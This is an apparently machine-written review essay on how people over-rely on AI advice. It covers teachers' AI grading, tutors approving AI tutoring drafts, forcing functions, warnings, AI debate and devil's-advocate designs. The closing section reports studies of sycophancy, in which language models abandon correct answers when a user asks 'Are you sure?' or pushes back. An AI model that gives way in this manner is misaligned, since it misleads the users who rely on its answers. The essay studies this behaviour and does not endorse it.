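Teachers seem readier to use AI for preparation than for marking. In the Greek sample, 48 per cent used it at least weekly to prepare lessons and 26 per cent had never tried it. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5, though this doesn't measure how much marking they delegate. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a pilot with 20 school teachers. The teachers' reports and the platform's logs showed that they didn't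 treat the AI's output as final, and that they valued its comments even when they doubted its scores. One teacher in *Relief or displacement?* (2025) had copied student work into an AI "a few times" for help with grading, which raises a privacy problem.

### Marking before seeing the AI's mark

A teacher who marks work before seeing the AI's score can't be swayed by that score while marking. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) recommends withholding the AI's decision until the end for this reason, but doesn't test the recommendation. Goulas and colleagues had no group that marked first, so their experiment can't confirm that marking first helps.

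The AI can then act as a second reader. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) compares an instructor's marks with GPT's on 70 handwritten exams of six questions each to find inconsistent grading. A teacher who reread only the 10% of answers where the two marks differed most would reread 42 instead of 420. The software should flag these answers without showing whether the AI's mark was higher or lower, because the teacher could otherwise just move his mark towards the AI's. He would still miss any answer that he and the AI had misjudged in the same way.

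Two registered trials include the missing comparison with teachers who see no AI mark. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), Goulas's team planned to split teachers into three groups of about 500, who would see no suggestion, an AI mark, or an AI mark with a short rationale. Some of the AI marks would be deliberately wrong. In *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali planned to compare the marks given by teachers with no AI, an untrained AI, or a trained AI.

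### Tutors who approve an AI's messages

In the LearnLM trial, human tutors read every message the AI drafted before pupils saw it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi, reports the trial, which involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Pupils who got a question wrong received either a pre-written hint or a chat. The platform randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM with a tutor who could approve, edit or rewrite its drafts. LearnLM's instructions included the pupil's wrong answer and the misconception behind it.

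| Share answering correctly | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with tutor's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The next-topic question is the better measure of learning, because pupils answered it without help. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, with a range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 better, so the two may be equally good. Both did better than the pre-written hints. A tutor watched every pupil's use of LearnLM, so the trial can't show how much the supervision added.

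The tutors approved 74.4 per cent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts without edits. About 44 per cent of their edits changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience, and 20 per cent changed the tone. The tutors mostly contributed their knowledge of the children, which a check for factual errors would not measure.

Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested a similar arrangement for essays in an American economics course with 354 students. Eleven teaching assistants gave feedback on first drafts, either on their own or with AI suggestions for each item on the marking rubric. Students swapped conditions for the second assignment. The screen already showed the AI's assessment of each item, but the assistants had to enter the score and the final comment themselves.

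Students whose teaching assistants had AI suggestions improved their drafts by 23 percentage points, compared with 17 for the other students. The suggestions didn't save the assistants time, but assistants who had them wrote almost twice as much feedback and scored more consistently. They may have scored more consistently because they applied the rubric better, or because they were all influenced by the same AI. The students' improvement is also uncertain, because GPT-4o scored the drafts using the same process that generated the suggestions, so students may have learned to match how GPT-4o applies the rubric.

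On a test after the revision, students who had received AI-assisted feedback averaged 59 per cent, and the others averaged 56. The people marking the test didn't know which feedback each student had received. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference, but their statistical model held the quality of the revised essay constant, which would hide any learning that came from revising it better.

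### What a high approval rate means

A tutor who approves most drafts may have found them good or may have barely read them. Suppose two tutors each review 100 drafts, ten of which contain a mistake. One changes nine of the bad drafts and one good one. The other changes ten drafts more or less at random and catches one mistake. Both tutors approve 90 per cent of the drafts.

The school could tell the two tutors apart by planting 20 mistakes in each one's queue over a term. It would block any that a tutor approved before a pupil could see them. The careful tutor would catch about 18 and the other about two. The mistakes have to resemble those the AI really makes. A tutor who spots "7 × 8 = 54" is reading the messages, but he might still approve a fluent explanation of a misconception the pupil doesn't have.

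The LearnLM team reports only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, but the count comes from a later review of only the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten. Any mistakes in the 2,691 drafts they had approved would not have been counted. The tutors who supervised LearnLM also did the review, so they might have missed the same mistake twice. The true error rate may well be low, because LearnLM had a lot of information about each question, but this count isn't enough to show that.

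Lu's figures can be used to estimate roughly how many of the AI's errors the assistants missed. The assistants kept 88.7 per cent of the AI's verdicts and changed 11.3 per cent. On a separate sample of 2,100 verdicts, a human expert disagreed with the AI on 15.4 per cent. If the AI was equally accurate on the essays the assistants marked, and every change they made corrected an error, 4.1 per cent of verdicts would still be wrong, and the assistants would have missed at least 27 per cent of the AI's errors. The estimate is uncertain because an assistant might sometimes have been right where the expert was wrong, but the 88.7 per cent agreement does not by itself show that the AI was accurate.

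People also correct AI less often when correcting it takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people that found this effect when the AI's suggestions were wrong. A screen with a large "approve" button and a slow editing form will therefore raise the approval rate whether or not the drafts are good. In EdSurge's *I built an AI grading tool*, a teacher says a student thanked him for feedback that his software had written. He added a step that let him edit, reject or return the feedback in one pass, and concluded that review has to mean checking the work against the rubric.

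### Preparing lessons

Teachers preparing lessons can often check AI output against the textbook. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) reports that one teacher generated a twelve-question test with AI and found that only three or four questions matched the prescribed book. He kept using AI for tests but checked each one against the book. A vice-principal restricted ChatGPT after an answer contradicted the textbook. These mistakes were easy to find because the teachers knew the syllabus and had the book to hand.

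One participant in the study warned that AI can give incorrect content a polished structure, and that a teacher who doesn't know the subject would pass it on to the class. Another failed twice to teach a lesson with AI support, then succeeded after going back to the primary textbook. He now reads the textbook first and uses AI only once he understands the topic. His rule still allows him to use AI to adapt a worksheet, as another teacher did for pupils at different levels in a multilingual rural classroom, relying on the AI's Urdu.

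## Slowing users down: forced reflection and warnings

A teacher who makes it a rule to read the textbook before opening the AI can break that rule on a busy evening. A cognitive forcing function builds a similar rule into the software, so the user has to think before continuing. A warning requires only the user's attention. Both are meant for people who could catch an error but don't look for one.

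### How forcing functions should work

The idea comes from medicine, where many wrong diagnoses come from doctors who know enough but put the facts together badly. Hospitals have tried checklists, a pause before the diagnosis becomes final, and requiring doctors to rule out an alternative first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They argue that people rarely evaluate each AI answer. Instead, people form a general impression of how good the AI is, and an explanation adds to that impression even if they don't read it closely. Interrupting people as they decide should make them look at the answer itself.

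Forced reflection takes four main forms. The user may have to answer first, which gives her something to compare with the AI's answer. She may have to wait for the advice, in the hope that she forms a guess in the meantime. She may have to request the advice, because people sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for and may read an explanation more closely if they asked for it. Or she may have to answer a question about the advice before she can use it.

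All four depend on what the user already knows. If the doctoral student had been required to name a statistical test before seeing the AI's choice, she might have remembered the chapter on clustered data. But she might also have named the same wrong test and felt more certain when the AI's matched hers.

### An experiment with meals

Buçinca's participants saw a photograph of a meal. They had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour, choosing both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and so advised people to replace something already low in them.

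The team recruited 260 Americans online and analysed results from 199. Most of the people it dropped had repeatedly chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each participant used two randomly chosen designs and answered 12 scored questions with each.

| Design | What the participant got |
|---|---|
| No AI | The photograph and the two lists |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestion and explanation, immediately |
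| Uncertainty | The same, with a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure |
| Answer first | The suggestion after choosing alone, with a chance to change the answer |
| Wait | The suggestion after 30 seconds of "AI is processing the image" |
| On request | A button that revealed the suggestion |

The last three are forcing functions. The team compared them as a group with the two designs that gave advice immediately.

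| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: removed the ingredient it suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All questions: removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing functions reduced overreliance for the first choice by 16 percentage points (d = 0.36). For the full decision, the share of people who followed the wrong advice fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing function still did much worse than people with no AI.

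Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that forcing would also raise accuracy over all the questions, but it didn't. If people caught more of the AI's errors without doing better overall, they must have done worse when it was right. The paper doesn't report this loss, but its averages imply that on questions where the AI was right, people with immediate advice removed the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time, and people with a forcing function about 67 per cent. Per 100 questions, forcing therefore gained about five correct answers where the AI was wrong and lost about four where it was right.

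The loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. If it is real, the same forcing functions would do more harm than good with a more accurate AI. With an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time, users would gain about two correct answers per 100 and lose between four and five.

The three forcing functions didn't differ reliably from one another. Only about 47 people used each design, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference. It gives no good reason to prefer making users answer first over making them wait.

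### Who benefited and who objected

The paper reports that forced reflection mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The team worried that it might widen the gap between keen and reluctant thinkers. That would matter to teachers because reluctant students probably need the most help.

The evidence that forcing helps high scorers more than low scorers is weaker than it seems, because the paper reports no test of whether the two groups' gains differed. When the AI was wrong, high scorers made both choices correctly 2 per cent of the time with immediate advice and 11 per cent with forcing, while low scorers went from 3 to about 7 per cent. Only the high scorers' gain was significant, but that doesn't show that the gains differed. On the choice of what to remove, both groups improved significantly, high scorers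 from 8 to 29 per cent and low scorers from 9 to 26.

According to the abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, people rated the forcing functions as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but they didn't find the task more difficult and said they would like to use the system about as much (3.62 against 3.78).

The stronger claim rests on correlations. People who liked and trusted the system less did better when the AI was wrong. Effective designs may annoy people, but people who notice that the AI keeps missing the main ingredient also have good reason to trust it less. High scorers disliked forcing most clearly, rating it 3.44 for preference against 3.75 for immediate advice. Low scorers had no clear preference.

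### Questioning an AI's plan

None of these designs asked people a question about the advice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such questions about the plans many AI tools now show before carrying out a request. A plan lets users check whether the AI has understood them, but they can accept it as carelessly as any other output.

In their online experiment, 214 people in Britain and the United States reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced in advance for five writing tasks. Three plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. The plan for analysing product reviews had a wrong step, the plan for reorganising meeting minutes lacked an essential step, and the plan for summarising a news article had irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered an assigned question, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted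 feedback that accepted faulty work as overreliance.

One group had to pick a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed about the project. They could choose from answers that GPT-4o had written or enter their own. A second group had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and the control group just clicked "Proceed".

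Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the "what if" group, with a Cramér's V of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the two groups were nearly equal in size, the gap was at most about 19 percentage points. No other difference in overreliance was significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing. The assumptions group also judged the work more accurately than the "what if" group (V = 0.12) and changed their readiness ratings more often than the control group (V = 0.12). Changing a rating doesn't always improve it, however.

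The significance test also contains the doctoral student's mistake. The 95 people in the assumptions and "what if" groups each judged three faulty plans, and the reported effect size implies that the test treated these as 285 independent judgements. But each person's judgements are probably correlated. If that correlation were 0.3, the corrected p-value would rise from 0.008 to about 0.07.

Ghosh and colleagues fitted a second model that allows for repeated judgements, but its results contradict their main text. In the model, the assumptions group's accuracy is 33 per cent and the control group's is 52 per cent, whereas in the main text the assumptions group is the most accurate. People also do better on faulty plans than on sound ones in the model, but worse in the main text. Both reversals would make sense if the team had swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in the model. Until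 they clear this up, the assumptions question is promising, but the evidence for it is uncertain.

Answering both questions brought no reliable improvement over answering one. People found answering both more mentally demanding than answering the assumptions question alone (r = 0.12), although overall workload didn't differ significantly between the four groups. They also rated both questions together as more helpful than the assumptions question (r = 0.17) or the "what if" question (r = 0.10) alone. The paper's abstract says that users found "what if" more helpful, but the ratings for "what if" and the assumptions question didn't differ significantly. Of 12 other people who tried both questions in interviews, six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred "what if".

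The interviews suggest how a question about assumptions can help. One participant had skimmed the AI's draft and didn't know where to start checking. When the software asked about assumptions, they went back to a step in the plan and saw that the AI had relied on information that wasn't in the source material. Both this question and the "what if" question led people back to sources they had ignored. Some found the "what if" question more taxing, and one said it "interrupted my thought process".

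The question "What does this step assume about the pupils?" is close to what the doctoral student's supervisor asked. The multiple-choice version might not help her, because a model that did not account for the clustering may also omit independence from its list of assumptions. She should therefore write her own answer before she sees any options.

### Steps for people who write with AI

When researchers use AI to write from a source, as they often do, a forcing function can direct them to that source. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of work in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, where the AI's text contained hallucinated content. Blanchard and colleagues list the study's interventions as "formulate, read-first, highlight", and its outcome as whether people copied, added to, edited or corrected the AI's text. Those outcomes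 are worth keeping separate, because someone can rewrite a hallucinated sentence thoroughly and leave the false claim in it.

The student could apply the same steps to each citation. She would find the supporting passage, as in any reference check, but put the claim in her own words before looking at the AI's version.

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built an editor that shows writers how much they have borrowed from AI. The writer pastes in any AI text she has consulted, and as she writes, bars at the side of the screen show how closely her draft matches it.

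The design follows from an experiment in which 47 people each did two writing tasks about an O. Henry short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. When the AI gave a complete answer to an analytical question, people who saw it wrote texts closer to it in vocabulary, structure and sentiment than people who didn't. When it gave bullet points for a creative task, only the sentiment was reliably closer. Because the format and the task changed together, the experiment can't show that bullet points preserve independence. Of the 37 people who said they had used the suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction and only 10 mentioned wording or paraphrasing, so people can absorb more of an AI's text than they realise.

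Four university students then tried the editor. One noticed a bar jump after pasting in AI text, and another kept trying to lower the bars. The panel was meant to encourage reflection, but a third student took it as a sign that there was room for more AI, concluding, "I could rely more on it".

Welzel and Vincent didn't measure whether the editor helped anyone catch an error, and similarity is a poor guide to that. If the student paraphrases "the test is valid because the sample is large", the similarity bars fall even though the claim is still wrong, and they rise if she quotes a correct definition exactly. The editor may help a writer who wants to keep her own voice, but a supervisor shouldn't treat a low similarity score as proof that she has checked anything.

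### Why constant warnings do so little

Most chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu tested this warning on medical students using ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning. Students who saw "ChatGPT can make mistakes" were no less inclined to take its advice than those who saw no warning.

This isn't surprising, because a warning that never changes can't tell the user which answer is wrong. When she sees new evidence, her odds that an answer is wrong should change like this:

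new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the answer is wrong) / (chance of seeing it if the answer is right).

A warning that appears under every answer doesn't change the odds that a particular answer is wrong. Consider a student who uses an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time and overrules it only when an answer is at least twice as likely to be wrong as right. The student needs evidence at least 18 times as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a right one.

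A constant warning can still help someone who thought the AI never made mistakes, because she learns that every answer is a little less certain than she believed. If she then checks more answers, the warning has done some good, but she still has to find the time and decide which answers to check. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires labels that tell people they are dealing with AI, and these labels have the same limitation.

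People can distrust AI in general and still be misled by particular errors. Blanchard and colleagues report that after Spearing's team warned people about AI as a source of information, those people trusted AI less, but AI-generated misinformation influenced their reasoning about as much as before. The company that posts a warning may also advertise the same tool as reliable, which could cancel any caution the warning produces.

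Warnings sometimes change behaviour. According to Blanchard and colleagues, Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people law school reasoning questions and asked them to estimate numbers from images. They tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words where the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, which suggests people became more cautious about right and wrong answers alike. In some conditions people were more confident after relying on the AI badly, so an intervention that makes people hesitate can also leave them more confident in a wrong answer.

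### When the AI states its uncertainty

Unlike a constant warning, an uncertainty statement can help users decide which answers to check, provided wrong answers are more likely to carry it than right ones. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and marks six of the wrong ones and nine of the right ones as uncertain. Six of the 15 marked answers are then wrong, compared with four of the 85 unmarked ones.

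| | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked uncertain | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Not marked | 85 | 4 | 5% |

The student would find six of the ten errors by looking up the 15 marked answers. If she picked answers at random, she would have to look up about 60 to find as many. A wrong answer is six times as likely to be marked as a right one, but it would have to be 18 times as likely for her to replace a marked answer without checking. She should treat the mark as a reason to look and remember that four errors are unmarked. If she assumes an unmarked answer has been verified, she may miss those errors more often than before.

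The wording of a warning also matters. Welzel and Vincent cite an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, which used medical questions to compare first-person with impersonal statements of doubt. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, though the size of the effect depended on the phrasing.

Language models have an internal measure of confidence, which their confident prose often hides. Blanchard and colleagues report that when Steyvers and colleagues adjusted a model's explanations to reflect this measure, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. General warnings mostly fail to bring this improvement. The method is limited by how well the model's internal confidence matches its accuracy, since a model that is confidently wrong will still produce a confident explanation.

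The evidence isn't all favourable. Buçinca's team tested a design that showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. People did no better with it than with the explanation alone, perhaps because a percentage on the screen is easy to ignore.

### Comparing the methods

The estimate of right answers rejected in the first row comes from the averages in the meal experiment.

| Method | What the user must do | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Time cost | Did the benefit last? |
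|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, wait or request | Choose alone, sit through a delay or click a button | 64% fell to 48% on the first choice | About 28% rose to 33% | 30 seconds for the wait | Not tested |
| Assumptions question | Say what a step takes for granted | Fewer than with "what if", not reliably fewer than with no question | No reliable change | No figure; no measurable rise in workload | Not tested |
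| "What if" question | Say what happens if a key step fails | Most of the four groups | No reliable change | No figure; no measurable rise in workload | Not tested |
| Both questions | Answer one after the other | No reliable change | No reliable change | No figure; more demanding than assumptions alone | Not tested |
| Constant warning | Read one line | No change among medical students; fewer in some of Bo's settings | – | Almost none | – |
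| Stated uncertainty | Notice it and check | Fewer with some wordings | – | Any checks it prompts | – |
| Similarity display | Paste in AI text and watch the bars | Not measured | Not measured | Pasting each text | Not tested |

The column on lasting benefit is the most worrying for a teacher. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average, and Ghosh's took about an hour. Neither tested people without assistance afterwards, so we can't tell from these experiments whether forced reflection protects a skill or only improves answers while the software requires it.

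### Alert fatigue and when to interrupt

Short experiments also can't show alert fatigue, in which people who get frequent, mostly unnecessary alerts start dismissing them unread. Participants had good reason to take the interruptions seriously, because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals and three of the five writing tasks. If an AI is wrong 2 per cent of the time and every answer triggers a question, 49 of 50 questions will be about correct answers. Bainbridge saw that operators could fill in a log without noticing the numbers, and a student could likewise fill in a box about assumptions without thinking about them.

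Three of the people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed criticised the assumptions question after only a handful of tasks, mostly because the AI's reasoning seemed clear to them. One called it "more annoying than helpful".

Interruptions also take more time per prevented error as errors become rarer. In the meal experiment, forcing functions stopped people from accepting a wrong first choice about four times per 100 questions. The 30-second wait would add 50 minutes per 100 questions, or about 12 minutes for each wrong acceptance prevented if it worked as well as the average forcing function. If the AI were wrong 2 per cent of the time and the wait prevented the same share of wrong acceptances, preventing each one would take more than two and a half hours.

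Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strongest forcing functions for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Software would need a way to predict those cases, but a supervisor can often name them. He could require the doctoral student to write down which statistical test she would use, and why, before she opens the AI, because a mistake there could set her back months. He doesn't need to interrupt her when she asks the AI to relabel a graph.

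He should also check whether she still thinks about the question after answering it ten times. He could plant an error in an analysis in the first week and another, about equally hard to spot, two months later, and repeat this with several students. If they catch fewer errors the second time but still fill in every box, the question has become a formality, and he should ask it less often or change it.

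## Inviting users to disagree with the AI

A user can answer every question the software asks and still never seriously consider that the AI might be wrong. Designers have tried four ways of inviting disagreement: telling users that they may reject the answer, having the AI state objections to its own answer, having a second AI argue the other side, and having the AI challenge what the user thinks. The differences matter because an objection to the AI's answer and an objection to the user's can push her in opposite directions. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) note in *Who Does What?* that many proposals for giving AI new roles in decisions include no test of those roles.

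### Permission to say no

Telling users that they may overrule the AI takes the least effort of these methods and has the least evidence behind it. Researchers don't appear to have compared people who got only this invitation with people who got the same answers without it, so we don't know how it affects how often people accept wrong answers or reject right ones. It may have little effect, because participants in most reliance experiments can already reject the AI's answer, and Marcoccia's participants, who could always say "I don't know", rarely did so once they had AI. Permission might matter more to a junior researcher who isn't sure whether she may overrule a tool her supervisor chose.

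A more specific instruction may work better. In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked students with strong views on the death penalty to evaluate two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People tend to find the study that supports their side more convincing. Asking the students to be as objective and unbiased as possible didn't help. The bias largely disappeared when the experimenters told them to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

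The doctoral student could "consider the opposite" by asking whether she would have accepted the AI's test if it had shown that the reading programme didn't work. If she would have looked for a mistake then, she should look for one now. But if she would have accepted either result, the question won't help, because her problem is that she doesn't know about clustered data.

### Objections to the AI's own answer

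Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested AI advice that came with reasons why it might be wrong. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. On each of 30 problems, people answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. Afterwards they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI out of ten. Without these reasons, doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower.

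The comparison group saw only the AI's answer and confidence. A second group also saw one or two possible objections written by GPT-4o every time, and a third saw them only when their trust was above eight. When trust was that high, the third group's overreliance was 10 to 23 per cent lower than the comparison group's, and its accuracy was 8 to 20 per cent higher. A combined measure of wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected was 19 to 36 per cent lower, so the third group must also have rejected right answers less often in at least one setting.

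That is surprising, because an objection to a right answer gives people a reason to reject it. The objections may have worked partly by slowing people down. In a later experiment, a ten-second pause with no objections also reduced overreliance among people with high trust.

Constant objections helped less, and when the AI overstated its confidence, people with high trust did worse with them than with no objections, perhaps because they had stopped reading the objections closely. Each condition had only 20 or 30 people, and the results cover only cases in which the person at first disagreed with the AI, so they exclude mistakes the two shared. Ordinary software would also have to estimate when a user's trust is high, which Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't do reliably from people's behaviour.

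Researchers at Microsoft call such objections "provocations". The essay *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) argues for AI that critiques people's work, and Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues built such a tool for spreadsheets (*It makes you think*, 2025). They asked 24 people to shortlist either charity grants or films using criteria that an AI suggested. Half of them also saw a short critique of each criterion. In the paper's example, the AI suggests favouring specific proposals, and the provocation is that a more detailed proposal may not succeed.

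Drosos and colleagues concluded from interviews, and from what people said as they worked, that provocations can prompt critical thinking. They found no significant effect on how often people reflected aloud, on trust or on how much the shortlists differed from one another. A shortlist has no correct answer, so the study couldn't measure how often people accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones. The evidence for provocations is therefore mostly qualitative. The technique comes from older research by Salomon, in which regularly asking students questions about a text, such as what image they had formed from it, lastingly improved their reading comprehension. Nobody has yet shown that critiques of AI output have a similar lasting effect.

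### Arguments for both sides

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), people judged whether difficult claims about subjects such as Neptune's moons were true. One group saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, another saw ChatGPT argue for and against the claim, a third read passages from Wikipedia, and a baseline group had no help.

| Share of people who judged the claim wrongly | No help | AI verdict and explanation | AI arguments for both sides | Wikipedia passages |
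|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's verdict was wrong | 51% | 65% | 44% | 46% |
| AI's verdict was right | 39% | 13% | 27% | 21% |

Compared with people shown a single verdict, those shown two-sided arguments gave 21 fewer wrong answers per 100 claims on which the AI was wrong, but also 14 fewer right answers per 100 on which it was right. Two-sided arguments would therefore raise overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than 60 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT was right on 78 per cent of the claims. Reading the passages was about as effective at protecting people from its errors, but took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the explanation.

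Each condition had only 16 people, and the model was GPT-3.5. The model's weaknesses may have helped participants, because it sometimes argued for the true side when told to argue for the false one, and people noticed that both arguments reached the same conclusion. A newer model would probably argue for the false side more skilfully.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar claims about science and technology. People chose between a true and a false statement, read the debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In the comparison condition, people questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, which was the false one in half the sessions. Their accuracy hardly changed (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after).

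The gain from debate is less impressive given that guessing would score 50 per cent. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and with so few, a score of 57.6 per cent is not reliably better than guessing. Part of the rise could come from people giving up beliefs that were wrong more than half the time. The averages also combine people who switched to the right answer with people who gave it up because of the debate.

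Other evidence does favour hearing both sides over one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were correct about 70 per cent of the time after a debate, and every type of judge was more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single advocate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with a stronger advocate and became less accurate as a result. Hearing a second side may therefore matter more as models become more persuasive.

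### An AI that argues against the user

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that played devil's advocate. The 140 participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, which they could do alone with about 80 per cent accuracy. They first chose a category for each item. One group then saw the AI's recommendation, another saw evidence for and against each category, and a third saw evidence against the category they had picked, even when the AI agreed with them. The AI was right on 90 per cent of the items for half the participants and on 65 per cent for the others.

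With the less accurate AI, people who faced the devil's advocate made fewer mistakes on items the AI got wrong than people who saw a plain recommendation. With the more accurate AI, they made more mistakes on items the AI got right, and their final accuracy was lower than with a plain recommendation. Showing evidence for and against each category worked better than the devil's advocate when the AI was less accurate. Participants were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate, regardless of the AI's accuracy.

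The experiment provides little evidence about how well a devil's advocate protects people from an accurate AI's mistakes, because the accurate AI was wrong on only two of the 20 items. With the weaker AI, some of the benefit may come from hiding its answer rather than from challenging the user's, since people can hardly copy a recommendation they never see.

In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that people had more and better ideas when someone sincerely disagreed with their group than when someone played devil's advocate. This was true even when they knew that the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing. In a related experiment, role-played dissent led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. An AI instructed to object is also playing a role, so it may have the same weakness, but the experiments used human dissenters and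 measured how people thought rather than how many errors they caught.

Like a constant warning, an objection to every answer can't help the user decide which answers to doubt. She would learn more by comparing answers from different models, as one of Viana's students did, provided the second AI doesn't see the first one's answer. Unlike a devil's advocate, the second AI would then disagree only when it had reached a different answer. Suppose both AIs are right 90 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. They would disagree on about 18 of 100 questions, and the first AI would be wrong on about half of those, compared with 10 per cent of all questions. She would still miss any mistakes the two share.

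Some of the evidence on AI devil's advocates in groups comes from interviews. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior member felt less isolated because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another doubted that the discussion was worth the mental effort if the decision stayed the same. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) describes a pilot in a research methods and statistics course where a chatbot asked students Socratic questions. The students showed no gains on a standard test of critical thinking, and they used the chatbot to confirm their thinking, not to extend it.

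### When the model gives way

Many users challenge the AI by asking, "Are you sure?" Sycophancy makes the reply hard to interpret. If a model is as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one, the change is no evidence that the first answer was wrong.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an early experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46 per cent of their answers when asked if they were sure, and accuracy fell by 17 per cent. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked if they were sure abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had been uncertain about. They also abandoned between 6 and 52 per cent, depending on the model, of the fifth of correct answers they had been most certain about.

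Challenging an AI's answer can also lead it to correct mistakes. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had small open models answer multiple-choice questions, then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When one of them, Qwen3-4B, could write only about 70 words before answering again, it abandoned 8.4 per cent of its right answers and corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong ones. When it could write about 750 words, it abandoned 13.6 per cent of its right answers and corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 66 per cent to about 72.

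That result is less encouraging for a more accurate model. If a model that was right on 900 of 1,000 questions changed its answers at the same rates, it would abandon about 122 right answers and correct about 43 wrong ones. Roughly three in four of these changes would be for the worse. A better model might well abandon its right answers less often, but the user would need to know how often before she could learn anything from a changed answer.

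Lee's models had also given their first answers without any reasoning, so the challenge was their first chance to work the problem out. A neutral request to think it through might have helped as much. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that models almost never corrected short factual answers. One model had 81 answers that were still wrong after the question was repeated once. Asking several more times corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75 to 95 per cent, but that doesn't help a user who doesn't already know the answer.

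*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compared 11 challenges, including "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong", and found that models gave way more often to the more aggressive ones. A model may also concede in words without changing its answer. One model in Lee's study opened about 80 per cent of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only about 20 per cent of its correct answers.

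Instructing models not to give way when users disagree has had small effects. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), such an instruction raised the Qwen model's share of correct answers by at most 7.2 percentage points when the user stated a false belief. A similar instruction had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B in Lee's study. Lee could stop that model from abandoning right answers by altering its internal activity, but the model then almost stopped correcting wrong ones. If a model always holds firm or always gives way, its response to disagreement doesn't help the user judge whether its original answer was right.

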